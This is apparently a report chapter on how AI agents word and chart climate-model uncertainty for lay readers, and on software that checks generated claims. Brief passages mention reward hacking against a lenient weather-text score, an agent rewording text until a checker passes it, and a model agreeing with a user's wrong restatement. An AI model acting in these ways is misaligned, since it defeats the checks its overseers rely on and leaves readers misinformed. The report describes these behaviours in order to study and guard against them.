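The program would then supply the fixed phrase "seven of ten climate models project less summer rain and three project more, with changes from 28 percent less to 11 percent more". The language model would add the scenario, the remark about chance and anything else the engineer needs to understand the sentence.

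The agent should state any doubt about its own work in a separate sentence that names the problem, such as "I could not confirm that the data cover the valley rather than the hills above it." The engineer can settle that question with a phone call, unlike the disagreement among the ten models.

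## What lay readers take from words, numbers and charts of spread

The engineer now has a correct, carefully worded sentence giving the counts and the range from the ten climate models. The engineer may still conclude from it that drier summers have a 70 percent chance, or that the town's summers will swing between the two ends of that range.

Psychologists have studied such misreadings for decades, mostly with weather forecasts. Many of the experiments predate language agents, but they are still relevant because they test readers, who change much more slowly than models.

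### A 30 percent chance of what?

In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in public places in five cities what that forecast means. Respondents could answer that it would rain in 30 percent of the region, for 30 percent of the time, or on 30 percent of days like tomorrow.

Meteorologists mean the last of these. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of people did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. The most common choice there was "30 percent of the time", and people in all four cities rated the correct answer the least appropriate. Under both wrong answers, rain is certain and only its location or duration is in doubt.

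Several people in New York and Berlin volunteered that a 30% chance of rain means three out of ten meteorologists believe it will rain. A reader of the town's summary can just as easily make the reverse mistake and take the share of climate models that predict an outcome as the probability of that outcome.

Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the forecast more than the public, because it omits what the 30 percent is a percentage of. They describe a psychiatrist who used to warn patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, carried a 30 to 50 percent chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30 to 50 percent of their own sexual encounters.

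People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the correct meaning (the correlation was 0.2). The survey dates from 2002, but *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) cites a German study from 2020 in which most respondents still chose the area or the time.

"Summer rain decreases by 8 percent" also leaves out what is being compared. The figure compares averages over many summers, but a reader could take it to mean 8 percent less rain every summer, or 8 percent fewer rainy days. An agent can prevent this by adding a few words to explain what the figure measures.

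### IPCC terms with and without the numbers

The IPCC's likelihood terms have published definitions, so researchers can check whether readers understand them as intended. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes a survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each expressed.

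One group could look up the terms in the IPCC's conversion table. The other saw the range in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The share of estimates that fell within the IPCC's range was as follows:

| Term | Range in a separate table | Range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

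On average, readers' agreement with the IPCC's definitions rose from 27 to 40 percent when they saw the numerical range beside each term. Their errors leaned toward the middle of the scale, so they took "very likely" to be less likely than the IPCC meant and "very unlikely" to be more likely. An agent that uses these terms should therefore print the range beside the word. A link to a glossary is probably not enough, since the group with 27 percent agreement had the equivalent of one.

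Even when shown the numbers, most people gave an estimate outside the range. Some of these misses are harmless. For example, an estimate of 12 percent for "very unlikely" counts as a miss because the term covers only 0 to 10 percent. Some participants may have answered with their own view of climate change instead of the sentence's meaning. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news summary of the study, one of the researchers said that people's opinions affected how they read the sentences.

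The IPCC's definitions are also part of the problem. Budescu and other researchers calculated new cutoffs from how American participants use the four words in daily life, then tested them on the British and Australian answers. Agreement was about 40 percent, compared with 26 percent for the official ones. But a developer can't simply adopt the new cutoffs, because an answer that used "very likely" differently from the IPCC report it cites would confuse readers in a new way.

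Readers' interpretations of probability words vary even more when the words aren't defined. Joslyn and Savelli cite studies in which people took "likely" to mean anything from 50 to 99 percent, and "possible" to mean either about 5 percent or about 55 percent. An average for "possible" would match hardly any reader's interpretation.

### Road salt and the value of a probability

People may be able to use a probability even if they can't define one. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested this with a computer game in which 304 psychology students managed a town's road maintenance over 120 winter days. Each day they saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty.

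If p is the chance of freezing, not salting costs p × $6,000 on average. Salting is the better choice when this exceeds $1,000, which means when

p > 1,000 / 6,000, or about 17 percent

All players saw the expected temperature. One group saw nothing else, and the others also got a probability ("20% chance"), a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this") or a recommendation to salt or not. LeClerc compared their decisions with the best possible ones and asked how far they trusted the forecasts, on a scale from 1 to 5:

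| Forecast | Average shortfall per day | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 |
| With advice | $293 | 2.2 |
| With probability | $223 | 2.6 |
| With frequency | $205 | 2.8 |

Players given a probability or a frequency made clearly better decisions than those given only the temperature, and they trusted the forecasts more. The advice followed the 17 percent rule exactly, so obeying it would have produced perfect play. Yet the group given advice did not do significantly better than the group without advice. Its players knew that a computer system had weighed the forecast against the costs, but they never saw the probability behind a recommendation. An agent that only tells a water manager to "plan for shortages", without giving the probability, may be just as easy to ignore.

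These figures come from players who started with fairly accurate forecasts. Those who started with inaccurate ones did not benefit significantly from the probabilities, even after the forecasts improved. The players were also mostly teenagers playing for a few dollars. However, *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) reports that the benefits of numerical uncertainty do not depend on higher education.

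Salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was between 17 and 23 percent, but players who saw the probability salted less often in that range than players who didn't. The few who described a cutoff for salting put it at around 30 percent on average. They understood that 20 percent was a small chance but didn't realize it was high enough to justify salting. This matters for floods and droughts, where people often need to act on a small chance because the possible loss is large. An agent can help by working out the break-even point from the reader's own costs.

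### When a range looks like a high and a low

Many ensembles don't support a probability, so the agent has to report a range. Joslyn and Savelli describe experiments with a temperature forecast that showed a range as a bracket. The observed temperature had an 80 percent chance of falling inside the bracket. A prominent key explained this, but 36 percent of participants still misread the top of the bracket as the daytime high and the bottom as the nighttime low.

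Some readers mistook the uncertainty range in a temperature forecast for the day and night temperatures. Joslyn and Savelli call this a deterministic construal error, which means reading a statement of uncertainty as a definite forecast of something else. The researchers tried dashed lines, blurred ends, a key inside the graphic and a separate line showing the real difference between day and night, but about as many people made the error each time. Some made it even when the forecast gave one temperature with a plus-or-minus figure, although they had to calculate the two temperatures themselves.

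The error almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the graphic with a written range. According to a *Corrigendum* (2022) to the article, the text read "80% chance that the daytime high will be between 38F and 44F". Of the participants who saw this version, 94 percent correctly identified the high and low temperatures.

Joslyn and Savelli suspect that people prefer the simpler reading because it gives them only one outcome to think about, and that they stop looking at the key once they believe they understand the picture. People had also learned from weather websites to expect a high and a low. The error made some decisions about freeze and heat warnings worse, but overall, decisions were about equally good with the bracket and the text.

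In the engineer's case, a reader might take "from 28 percent less to 11 percent more" to mean the range from the driest to the wettest summer of the 2050s, or the difference between the hills and the valley. Adding the sentence "Each model gives one figure for the average summer" rules out both readings.

Readers also make assumptions about how likely each value in a range is. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave people ranges for the annual rainfall of invented towns. Joslyn and Savelli cite the study as evidence that people treat all values in a range as about equally likely. But *Public Understanding of Visual Representations of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts* found that readers assume something close to a bell curve, with the middle most likely. Since a reader may make either assumption, the agent should state the middle value as well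 as the ends.

### Five ways to draw an ensemble

An agent can also produce a chart, and the type of chart affects which mistakes readers make. The evidence below comes from studies that Joslyn and Savelli review.

| Display | Likely misreading | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Interval (a bracket or bar) | The ends are a forecast high and low | 36 percent of participants made this error |
| Fan chart (shaded bands around a median) | The median is the forecast and the bands don't matter | Some researchers warn of this, but in a test about ice on shipping routes, people decided as well as with a written probability |
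| Icon array (one symbol per case) | Each symbol is an equally likely outcome | This follows from the design, not from an experiment. Arrays help people with weak number skills understand disease risks |
| Individual paths (one line per member) | A place under a line is in more danger | People expected more hurricane damage where one of the randomly placed lines crossed their location |
| Hurricane cone (an outline around the possible paths) | The storm grows as it moves | People expected a larger, more damaging storm than when they saw individual paths, and some emergency managers made the error too |

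The cone widens because forecasters know less about where the storm will be in three days than tomorrow. People see the outline grow and conclude that the storm will grow. Individual paths reduce this error because they have no outline, but they introduce another. In the shipping test, they also made the forecast look more uncertain than other displays of the same data did.

For the town, an icon array would be the riskiest choice. Ten equal symbols, seven brown and three blue, would look the same as a 70 percent chance. A row of ten dots along a scale from less rain to more, each labeled as one climate model, would at least show that the projected changes differ in size as well as direction. Dot plots did well in a test with bus arrival times, but each dot in that test stood for a share of probability, and a climate model does not.

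Colored maps need particular care because specialists misread them too. In one study, a third of the professional weather forecasters took a stronger color to mean more rain when it meant a higher chance of rain. But in a wildfire experiment, people under time pressure made better evacuation decisions with a colored map than with text.

The true error rates may be higher than these studies suggest. In many of the studies, researchers told participants beforehand that the display showed uncertainty. Someone who comes across a chart in a report doesn't get that hint.

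Readers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a chart. In a study of climate graphics, how well people thought they understood a graphic was largely unrelated to whether they could answer questions about it, such as how many models project a decrease in summer temperature. Developers should test an agent's charts with questions like that one. Until they have, a written range is the safer default, and a chart can accompany it.

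### Ranges, hedges and trust

Many experts leave out uncertainty because they fear the public will stop trusting them. Some people in earlier studies did see a stated range as a sign of incompetence or dishonesty, though others saw it as a sign of honesty.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a vague statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust from 1 to 7:

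| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a vague statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small loss of trust with the range could be due to chance, unlike the loss with the vague statement. Across the first four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a vague statement lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

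Some of the lost trust may be reasonable. A range shows that the unemployment figure is off by 5 percent at most, while "somewhat higher or lower" sets no limit on the error, and people given the vague statement considered the number more uncertain. A cautious developer who tells an agent to hedge every sentence would therefore lose readers' trust without giving them anything they can use.

The format of the numbers also mattered. In an experiment with a news article about unemployment, giving a range beside the main figure did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but giving only the range did. A plus-or-minus figure also reduced trust in that experiment, but not in a later one about migration. The word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but readers also did not notice any uncertainty.

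The researchers then ran a test on the live BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Some saw a rate of 3.9 percent and others "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain but trusted it and the statisticians behind it just as much.

These results may not carry over fully to the town's rainfall. The unemployment totals and rates quoted above had narrow ranges, while the town's range runs from a large loss of rain to a clear gain. The figures in the experiments also described the present or the past. Stating the uncertainty may even increase trust in forecasts, as it did among the road-salt players. After a frost, a forecast that gave a chance of freezing looks less wrong than one that gave only a temperature above freezing. But the players saw the actual temperature each day, and nobody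 can check a projection for the 2050s that way.

When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range around a number, people did not consider the number significantly more or less certain. They noticed that there was uncertainty but not how much, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with. An agent could supply a comparison, for instance by pointing out that the models disagree even on whether rain will increase or decrease.

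### When a language model is the author

After a hurricane hit the US Gulf Coast in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an inaccurate, chatbot-made graphic of where dangerous winds might strike. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports the case and adds that experts believe such use is already widespread in disaster departments. Chatbots appeal partly because emergency managers often write in jargon and leave out information the public needs.

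*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* describes two online experiments in which 599 residents of China trusted government warnings more than AI warnings. Trust was highest when the two agreed. When they conflicted, people tended to follow the more severe warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. An accurate official forecast may therefore not calm readers if an agent exaggerates, as the weather assistant Stormwise did on quiet days without its normal prompt.

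Labels do not necessarily make readers more careful. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read a message written by a language model about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI wrote it, some that a human expert did, and some were told nothing. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the AI label did not weaken the effect.

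*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that telling people about the risks of using language models for health questions lowered their trust in the models. They thought the models less competent and less honest, and were less willing to follow their advice. But lower trust helps only when an answer is wrong, and a general warning doesn't identify which sentence the engineer should doubt.

Other researchers are testing public messages. A team at the University of Texas ran emergency preparedness advertisements on Facebook, some written by people and some by AI, and counted clicks, comments and likes, according to Texas Connect (2025). *To run or not to run* sets out an experiment in which 420 people see an alert from an AI or a human, with or without a mistake, to test how errors affect trust and willingness to comply.

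All of these studies concern trust, persuasion, attention or willingness to act. A reader could click on the town's rainfall summary, trust it and act on it while believing that every model projects 8 percent less rain. To find out whether readers make this mistake, researchers would have to show people an agent's paragraph about an ensemble and ask how many models project more rain. They could also run the road-salt game with forecasts worded by a language model.

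### Asking readers what they understood

The psychiatrist who prescribed Prozac eventually realized that he or she had never checked what patients took the percentage to mean. An agent can check this with its readers, which a printed report can't do. Doctors sometimes ask patients to repeat instructions in their own words, a method known as teach-back, and an agent could ask readers to restate a summary before they make an expensive decision.

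To check what readers understand, Joslyn and Savelli recommend that researchers start with an open question about what a display means. The same approach should suit an agent, which could ask, "How would you explain this result to a colleague?" Asking "Is that clear?" is nearly useless because people are poor judges of whether they understand, and asking "How uncertain is this projection?" reveals that the projection is uncertain.

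Suppose the engineer answers that there is a 70 percent chance of drier summers. The agent could reply:

> It isn't clear from the models whether your summers will get drier or wetter. Seven of the ten project less rain, but that doesn't mean the chance of less rain is 70 percent, because some of the models share parts of their code and nobody has worked out how likely each one is to be right.

This would be hard to fit into every summary, and most readers don't need it. In a conversation, the agent can give it only to those who do.

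The experiments support teach-back only indirectly, and a language model that tends to agree with its user might accept a wrong restatement. The engineer might also copy the agent's sentence without understanding it. A practical question, such as "Would a drain designed for less rain be safe in all ten models?", would reveal this better. Few people will put up with a quiz after every answer.

Follow-up questions from the reader are less of a burden, and they let the agent start with a short answer and give details on request. *Interaction Modulates Visual Interpretation and Trust in Uncertainty Visualizations* tested a similar idea by letting viewers control how much uncertainty they saw in humidity forecasts. Well-designed controls increased trust in the forecasts and the data. But a reader who believes all the models agree has no reason to ask whether they do, so the first answer must include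 any disagreement.

### The same ten models for a gardener and a water manager

The US National Academies advise forecasters to consider how people use a forecast when deciding how to present its uncertainty. An agent that adapts its answers to each reader, however, can end up telling them only what seems convenient. One safeguard is to keep the phrase with the counts and the range the same for everyone and let the language model adapt the rest.

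A gardener who wants to know which shrubs to plant might read:

> With moderate emissions, seven of ten climate models project less summer rain in your town by the 2050s and three project more. The projections range from 28 percent less to 11 percent more, with a middle result of about 8 percent less. These are averages over many summers, and single summers already differ from one another by much more than 8 percent. Shrubs that can stand both dry and wet summers are a safe choice whichever model is right.

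The answer gives the range in words because far more people misread the bracket than the text. It includes a middle value because, in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, that format reduced trust the least while still showing that the figure was uncertain. It mentions averages over many summers because, as Gigerenzer and colleagues found, readers who don't know what a percentage refers to will come up with their own interpretation. It includes the reason for its advice, since the road-salt players gained so little from advice without one.

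The water manager faces a larger decision. Suppose the reservoir can cope with a 20 percent loss of summer rain, an extension costs $1.5 million, and a shortage would cost $10 million. After the same two opening sentences about the ten models, the answer could continue:

> Two models project losses of 21 and 28 percent, which your reservoir could not absorb. The models are not a random sample of possible futures, so this does not mean that the chance of a shortage is 20 percent. The extension is worth its cost if that chance is above 15 percent, which a climate specialist would need to judge.

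This version compares the models with the reservoir's limit because the road-salt players did better when the forecast addressed the event that would cost them money. The limit also gives the manager a reference point for the range, which readers of the unemployment figures didn't have. This version includes the break-even point, 1.5 / 10, because players who saw a 20 percent chance of freezing often failed to act when they should have.

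The warning against reading two models in ten as a 20 percent chance has the weakest support. The mistake is plausible, but a clear explanation may not prevent it. More than a third of readers misread the temperature forecast even though a prominent key beside the bracket clearly explained it. If the manager is about to spend $1.5 million, the agent should ask what the manager thinks the two models mean.

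## Checking an answer automatically before it is shown

The engineer can't compare the agent's summary with the ten climate models, so software has to do it before the summary appears. A good checker would stop most of the faulty sentences in the earlier examples. A weak one may do more harm than none, because it marks faulty sentences as approved.

### One sentence, step by step

Suppose the agent drafts this answer:

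> Summers will be about 8 percent drier, and most models agree.

The checker first splits the draft into claims, usually with the help of a language model. It finds two here, a decrease of about 8 percent and agreement among most models. It should keep the original wording next to each claim, because shortening the first one to "rainfall change: −8 percent" would remove the word "will" before the checker could test it.

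The checker then classifies each claim, because each kind needs a different test:

| Kind of claim | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Value | "about 8 percent less rain" | Recompute the figure for the stated place, months, years and scenario |
| Comparison | "most models agree" | Count the models again |
| Trend | "summers have become drier" | Recompute the slope and its corrected margin of error |
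| Likelihood | "drier summers are likely" | Look for a probability that specialists have approved |
| Cause | "because storms pass further north" | Look for an analysis that isolates the cause |

Next, the automatic check links each claim to the calculation behind it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a way to do this for numbers that was developed at the World Bank. The language model attaches a hidden tag to each number to name a data record, and a separate program compares the number with that record. Only the program that displays the answer, not the model, can add a "verified" mark. Numbers without a tag appear unmarked, and numbers that fail the comparison get a warning.

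The comparison needs a tolerance, which the data's publisher can set. A drug dose might have to match exactly. A number introduced by "about" passes if

|stated value − computed value| ≤ max(δ, ρ × |computed value|)

where δ is a fixed margin and ρ is a share of the computed value. With δ at half a percentage point and ρ at 5 percent, the mean of −7.8 allows any figure from 7.3 to 8.3 percent less rain. "About 8 percent" passes.

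Whether an answer passes can depend on the rule for comparing numbers. Solatorio treats it as an error when a model gives the Philippines' economic growth as 6 percent instead of the official 5.7, but that 6 would pass under the paper's own rule for rounding to whole numbers. That rule also rounds both numbers before comparing them, so an incorrect 8.4 would pass when the correct value is 7.8. Rounding only the computed value would be safer.

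The comparison also does not check the words around a number. A winter figure in a sentence about summer passes if its tag names the winter record. The verifier that Datta and colleagues used for EpiNarrate similarly accepted a real percentage with its direction reversed.

The second claim in the draft also passes, since seven of ten is a majority. But this assumes that "agree" refers to the direction of the change. If the engineer takes it to mean that most models project about 8 percent, the claim is false, because only two of the ten (at −9 and −6) are within 2 points of that.

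Both numerical claims have now passed, but the sentence is still misleading. A rule about verbs catches part of the problem by rejecting "will", because a projection depends on a scenario and the draft doesn't name one. The last step compares the draft with a list of required content, which for rainfall might include the scenario, the range and the number of models on each side. The draft has none of these, so the software sends it back with a list of the missing items.

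Some evaluations use a language model to look for unfaithful statements. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) gives the model separate labels for claims that contradict the data, claims that the data can't confirm, and misleading statements.

### Correcting claims with a simulator

The checker described so far tests a text against results the agent has already computed. Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *SimulRAG*, run a simulator to correct claims that a language model made from memory. Their system works as follows:

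1. The model answers the question five times without any data.
2. It splits the answers into claims and merges the duplicates.
3. The software gives each claim a confidence score, which is higher if more of the five answers support it.
4. A language model decides whether the simulator could test the claim at all.
5. The model turns the question into simulator settings. The software runs the simulator and puts the output into a ready-made sentence.
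6. The model compares this sentence with every claim that is both testable and low in confidence. It keeps claims that fit, rewrites those that conflict, and leaves the rest alone.
7. The software drops claims that still have low confidence, and the model writes an answer from the others.

One test question is how much the Russian city of Syktyvkar will warm between 2006 and 2040 under a low-emissions scenario. The simulator's answer is 0.29 degrees Celsius. If only one of the five drafts claimed 1.5 degrees, the claim would probably get a low score, and the model would replace 1.5 with 0.29.

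Xu and colleagues tested SimulRAG on questions about climate, influenza and city traffic, mostly with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now very old. They compared it with simpler methods that gave the model the same simulator output but did not check claims one by one. On average, SimulRAG's answers contained 30.4 percent more true claims than those of the best simpler method, and the share of claims that were true was 16.3 percent higher. Checking 45 percent of the claims raised a combined score for precision and recall by 14.1 points, and checking the rest added only 2.2.

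SimulRAG saves this effort by accepting claims that several drafts share, which is also its main weakness. A model can easily make the same mistake five times, since even different models shared mistakes in the river trial. SimulRAG would give such a mistake a high confidence score and never check it.

The instructions also tell the model to assume that the simulator's sentence is completely accurate. For climate questions, that sentence gives a single temperature with no range, so "Syktyvkar will warm by 0.29 degrees" would pass, even though "will" and the second decimal place overstate the certainty. The reference answers came from the same simulators, so the test measures whether an answer agrees with a simulator, not whether the simulator is right.

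Checking can also introduce errors. Among roughly 21,000 claims, Xu and colleagues found about 165 explicit errors, about 70 percent of which arose when the model misread the right simulator output while rewriting a claim. The total seems too low, since the combined scores of 0.77 to 0.83 allow for many more false or missing claims. It probably counts only malfunctions of the procedure itself.

The software rejects simulator settings with a broken format, unknown names or impossible values, as it did in 30 of 600 test calls. It would still accept a wrong but possible setting, such as 2040 instead of 2050.

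### A test that almost any text can pass

A check can produce precise scores and still be very easy to pass. Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026), in *AFDBench*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write the technical forecast discussions that US National Weather Service meteorologists publish. The model received a forecast for a single time from a Google weather model. To measure whether its text followed that forecast, the researchers averaged three checks:

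- **Temperature:** The text gets full marks if any number in it lies within 3 degrees Fahrenheit of the forecast temperature, and half marks if one lies within 10.
- **Wind:** The correct wind direction appears somewhere.
- **Pressure:** The text correctly identifies high or low pressure.

The temperature check is far too lenient because it accepts any number close to the forecast temperature, even if that number measures something else. If the forecast is 68 degrees, a text that mentions 70 percent humidity passes. A text that lists 3, 9, 15 and so on up to 99 would pass at every temperature from 0 to 102 degrees without giving the reader any useful information. Ordinary discussions may also pass by chance because they cover several days and mention many temperatures.

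Training raised the average of the three checks from 0.881 to 0.940 on 1,033 discussions from two offices that the model hadn't trained on. The temperature check probably contributed nothing to this increase, because the model got full marks for temperature from the first step of training. If it did so in the final test as well, the average for wind and pressure must have risen from 0.82 to 0.91. That rise is hard to explain, since the training score for wind, pressure and air mass stayed close to 0.8 throughout.

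Singh and colleagues raise the possibility of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task. Their model might mention so many plausible temperatures that one is bound to fit. They conclude that it probably does interpret its input, because it scored 0.940 on the unfamiliar offices. That argument is weak because the final test used the same lenient rule. However, the model got full marks from the first step of training, which suggests that the rule was too easy all along, rather than that training taught the model to exploit it. No forecasters rated the texts, so it remains unclear whether the model interprets its input.

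A better check would test every temperature in the text and match each to its place and hour. Searching for particular phrases is also unreliable. In the weather-alert experiment, it found only 4 of 57 false reassurances.

### When all the parts agree and the answer is wrong

Even a strict comparison can only show that a text matches the results it summarizes, not that those results are correct. For example, if the agent's code flips every sign, the table, chart and text will all be wrong but still agree with each other.

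Liu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *SCIRIGOR*, measured how often this happens. They gave agents 100 tasks based on published studies, and for each task an agent had to deliver code, numerical results, a chart and written claims. The researchers compared the results with an independent recomputation. Separately, they tested whether the agent's claims and chart matched its own results:

| Consistency check | Passed when results were correct | Passed when results were wrong |
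|---|---|---|
| The claims match the agent's results | 91.8% | 91.0% |
| The chart matches the agent's results | 97.3% | 82.2% |

Checking that the claims match the results is almost useless for finding wrong results. About 51 percent of finished runs had correct results, and the chance of correct results is only about 0.2 percentage points higher when the claims match. When the chart matches, the chance is about 55 percent, so that check isn't much better.

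A correct sentence can also come from a faulty analysis. One task asks how extreme heat affects the workload of food-delivery riders. The analysis stores its results as logarithms, which an agent has to convert to percentages with the formula 100 × (eˣ − 1). An agent that converts the estimate but not the ends of the range can still write the right answer, an increase of 18.0 percent with a range of 12.6 to 23.6 percent, while its results file and chart show the unconverted range of 0.12 to 0.21.

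Most failures began before the agent started writing. Of 936 unsuccessful runs, 48.2 percent first went wrong when the agent selected or transformed the data, 30.1 percent when it failed to run the analysis or deliver a required file, and 11.9 percent when it computed the result. The other 9.8 percent first went wrong in the chart, the claims or the record of sources. Checking only the final text therefore targets the stage where the fewest failures begin.

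Liu and colleagues give each claim the score of the lowest-scoring step between it and the data, so if the choice of data scores 0.4 and every later step scores 1, the claim gets 0.4. They also accept alternative methods that experts approved in advance. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, got every step right in 18 of the 100 tasks. Newer models may do better, but a higher success rate would not make the consistency checks more informative.

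A benchmark has an answer key to check an agent's results against, but an assistant in real use does not. The nearest substitute is to recompute the main numbers from the original files with a tested tool that the agent did not use.

Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend checking the code before it runs, checking the data during the run (as in RADAR), and carrying out a critical review before release. The review matters because a file checker could not detect some errors, such as subtracting a reanalysis from a climate projection.

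### Programs, language models and people

The main kinds of checker have different strengths:

| Checker | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation by a program | Wrong numbers, signs and counts | Misleading wording, and any faulty method that it repeats |
| Text-entailment model | Statements that a source text doesn't support | Small changes to numbers, unless it has trained on them |
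| Language-model judge | Unsupported explanations, misleading wording | Reversed signs, and errors that sound plausible |
| Human reviewer | Unsuitable methods, invalid comparisons | One wrong sentence in a mostly correct text |

A text-entailment model decides whether one text supports another. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) trained a closely related model to judge claims that contain numbers. It accepted 95.8 percent of the true claims, which would look excellent in an ordinary test. When they changed the numbers to make the claims false, the model detected 6 to 12.5 percent of the false claims, depending on the type of change. It had probably learned to rely on similar wording and make little use of the values.

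Adding altered claims to the training data raised the catch rate to about 98 percent. But when the researchers left one type of alteration, hidden numbers, out of the training data, the model caught only 13 percent of the claims altered that way. Developers who train a checker on altered claims need to anticipate the types of error that will occur in use.

Large language models did better without special training, but they often missed reversed signs. GPT-5.4 Pro caught 90 percent of numbers replaced at random but only 39 percent of sign changes, such as 4 percent turned into −4 percent, though the second figure is rough because there were only 52 sign changes. It also rejected 22 percent of the true claims. In an earlier test, reported in *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025), GPT-5 caught a third of the sign changes. Showing Gemini 2.5 Flash examples of altered claims raised its detection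 rate from 59 to 88 percent but lowered the share of true claims it accepted from 72 to 63 percent.

These models are no longer current, and their successors may be more reliable. That hardly matters for a rainfall summary, because a program can compare two signs without ever making this mistake. Developers should use language models for the parts that a program can't check.

The choice of judge model can change a conclusion. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, had language models turn facts into sentences. Some of the facts were deliberately false, to test whether the models would distort data that contradicted their knowledge. On a five-point faithfulness scale, Kimi K3 rated the texts based on false facts only 0.05 points lower than those based on true ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, which agreed less well with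 human ratings, rated them 0.18 points lower. A developer who used only DeepSeek would probably have overestimated the problem.

Kimi also gave higher scores than people did, by 0.35 points for texts based on true facts and 0.16 for texts based on false ones. A judge may therefore overrate a text more when it matches the judge's training data. "Summers will get drier" matches most of what that data contains about climate change, so a judge might pass the claim too readily for a town where the simulation data show the opposite.

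Developers often defend a judge by reporting that it agrees with humans, but the level of agreement depends on which humans they compare it with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers.

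People are unreliable checkers too, for a different reason. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) found that reviewers seem to judge a summary by their overall impression, although one false sentence should be enough to fail it. In the study, five language models reread summaries from four collections of texts that people had labeled faithful. All five models objected to the same sentence in 2, 7, 14 and 40 percent of the summaries in the four collections, respectively. A manual check of 78 such sentences confirmed 61 of the objections. Reviewers would probably be more reliable if they saw one claim at a time, next to the data it depends on.

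### How many errors remain

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, each has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and the checker catches 90 percent of the wrong ones. The chance that a given claim is wrong and gets through is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.005. If the claims are independent, the chance that at least one error remains is

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰ = 0.095

so about one answer in ten still contains an error. Other catch rates give these results:

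| Wrong claims caught | Answers with at least one error left |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| 39% | 46% |
| 90% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 1.0% |

Shorter answers are less likely to contain an error the checker missed. With five claims instead of 20, a checker that catches 90 percent of errors leaves an error in 2.5 percent of answers. Two checkers that each catch 90 percent would together catch 99 percent, but only if their misses are independent. Combining two language models that both have trouble reading positive and negative signs would help much less.

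Real errors also tend to come in groups. If the agent opened the wrong file, nearly all 20 claims may be wrong. With errors grouped this way, fewer answers would contain any, but those answers would be wrong throughout, and a checker that relied on the same file would miss those errors. The calculation also does not count omissions.

The 90 percent is an assumption, and some tests suggest that judges can do better. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), a person found 46 unsupported claims in a sample of 101. Gemini 3 Flash had caught all 46 and GPT-5.2 had caught 45. However, the researchers had chosen the sample so that Gemini had accepted about half of the claims and rejected the rest, while in ordinary use a judge may accept nearly all the claims it checks.

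Suppose a judge accepts 96 of 100 claims, including 3 wrong ones, and correctly rejects the other 4. It has caught only 4 of the 7 errors, or 57 percent. Yet when 3 in 96 accepted claims are wrong, a sample of 50 accepted claims would contain no errors about one time in five.

The judges in that study also raised 3 to 5 false alarms among the 55 supported claims. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, an answer with 19 correct claims has a 62 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A system that withheld every answer with a flagged claim would withhold most of its good answers.

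### When to revise, withhold or escalate

The system should therefore run a second test on a flagged claim before deciding what to do. If the data contain the right answer and the correction is simple, the agent can revise the text by replacing a wrong number, naming the scenario or adding the missing range. The checker then has to test the whole text again, because rewriting caused most of the explicit errors in SimulRAG. Developers should also limit the number of attempts. In the river trial, repeated repairs turned many crashes into silent errors, and if an agent keeps rewording a sentence until it passes, the test may simply have missed the error.

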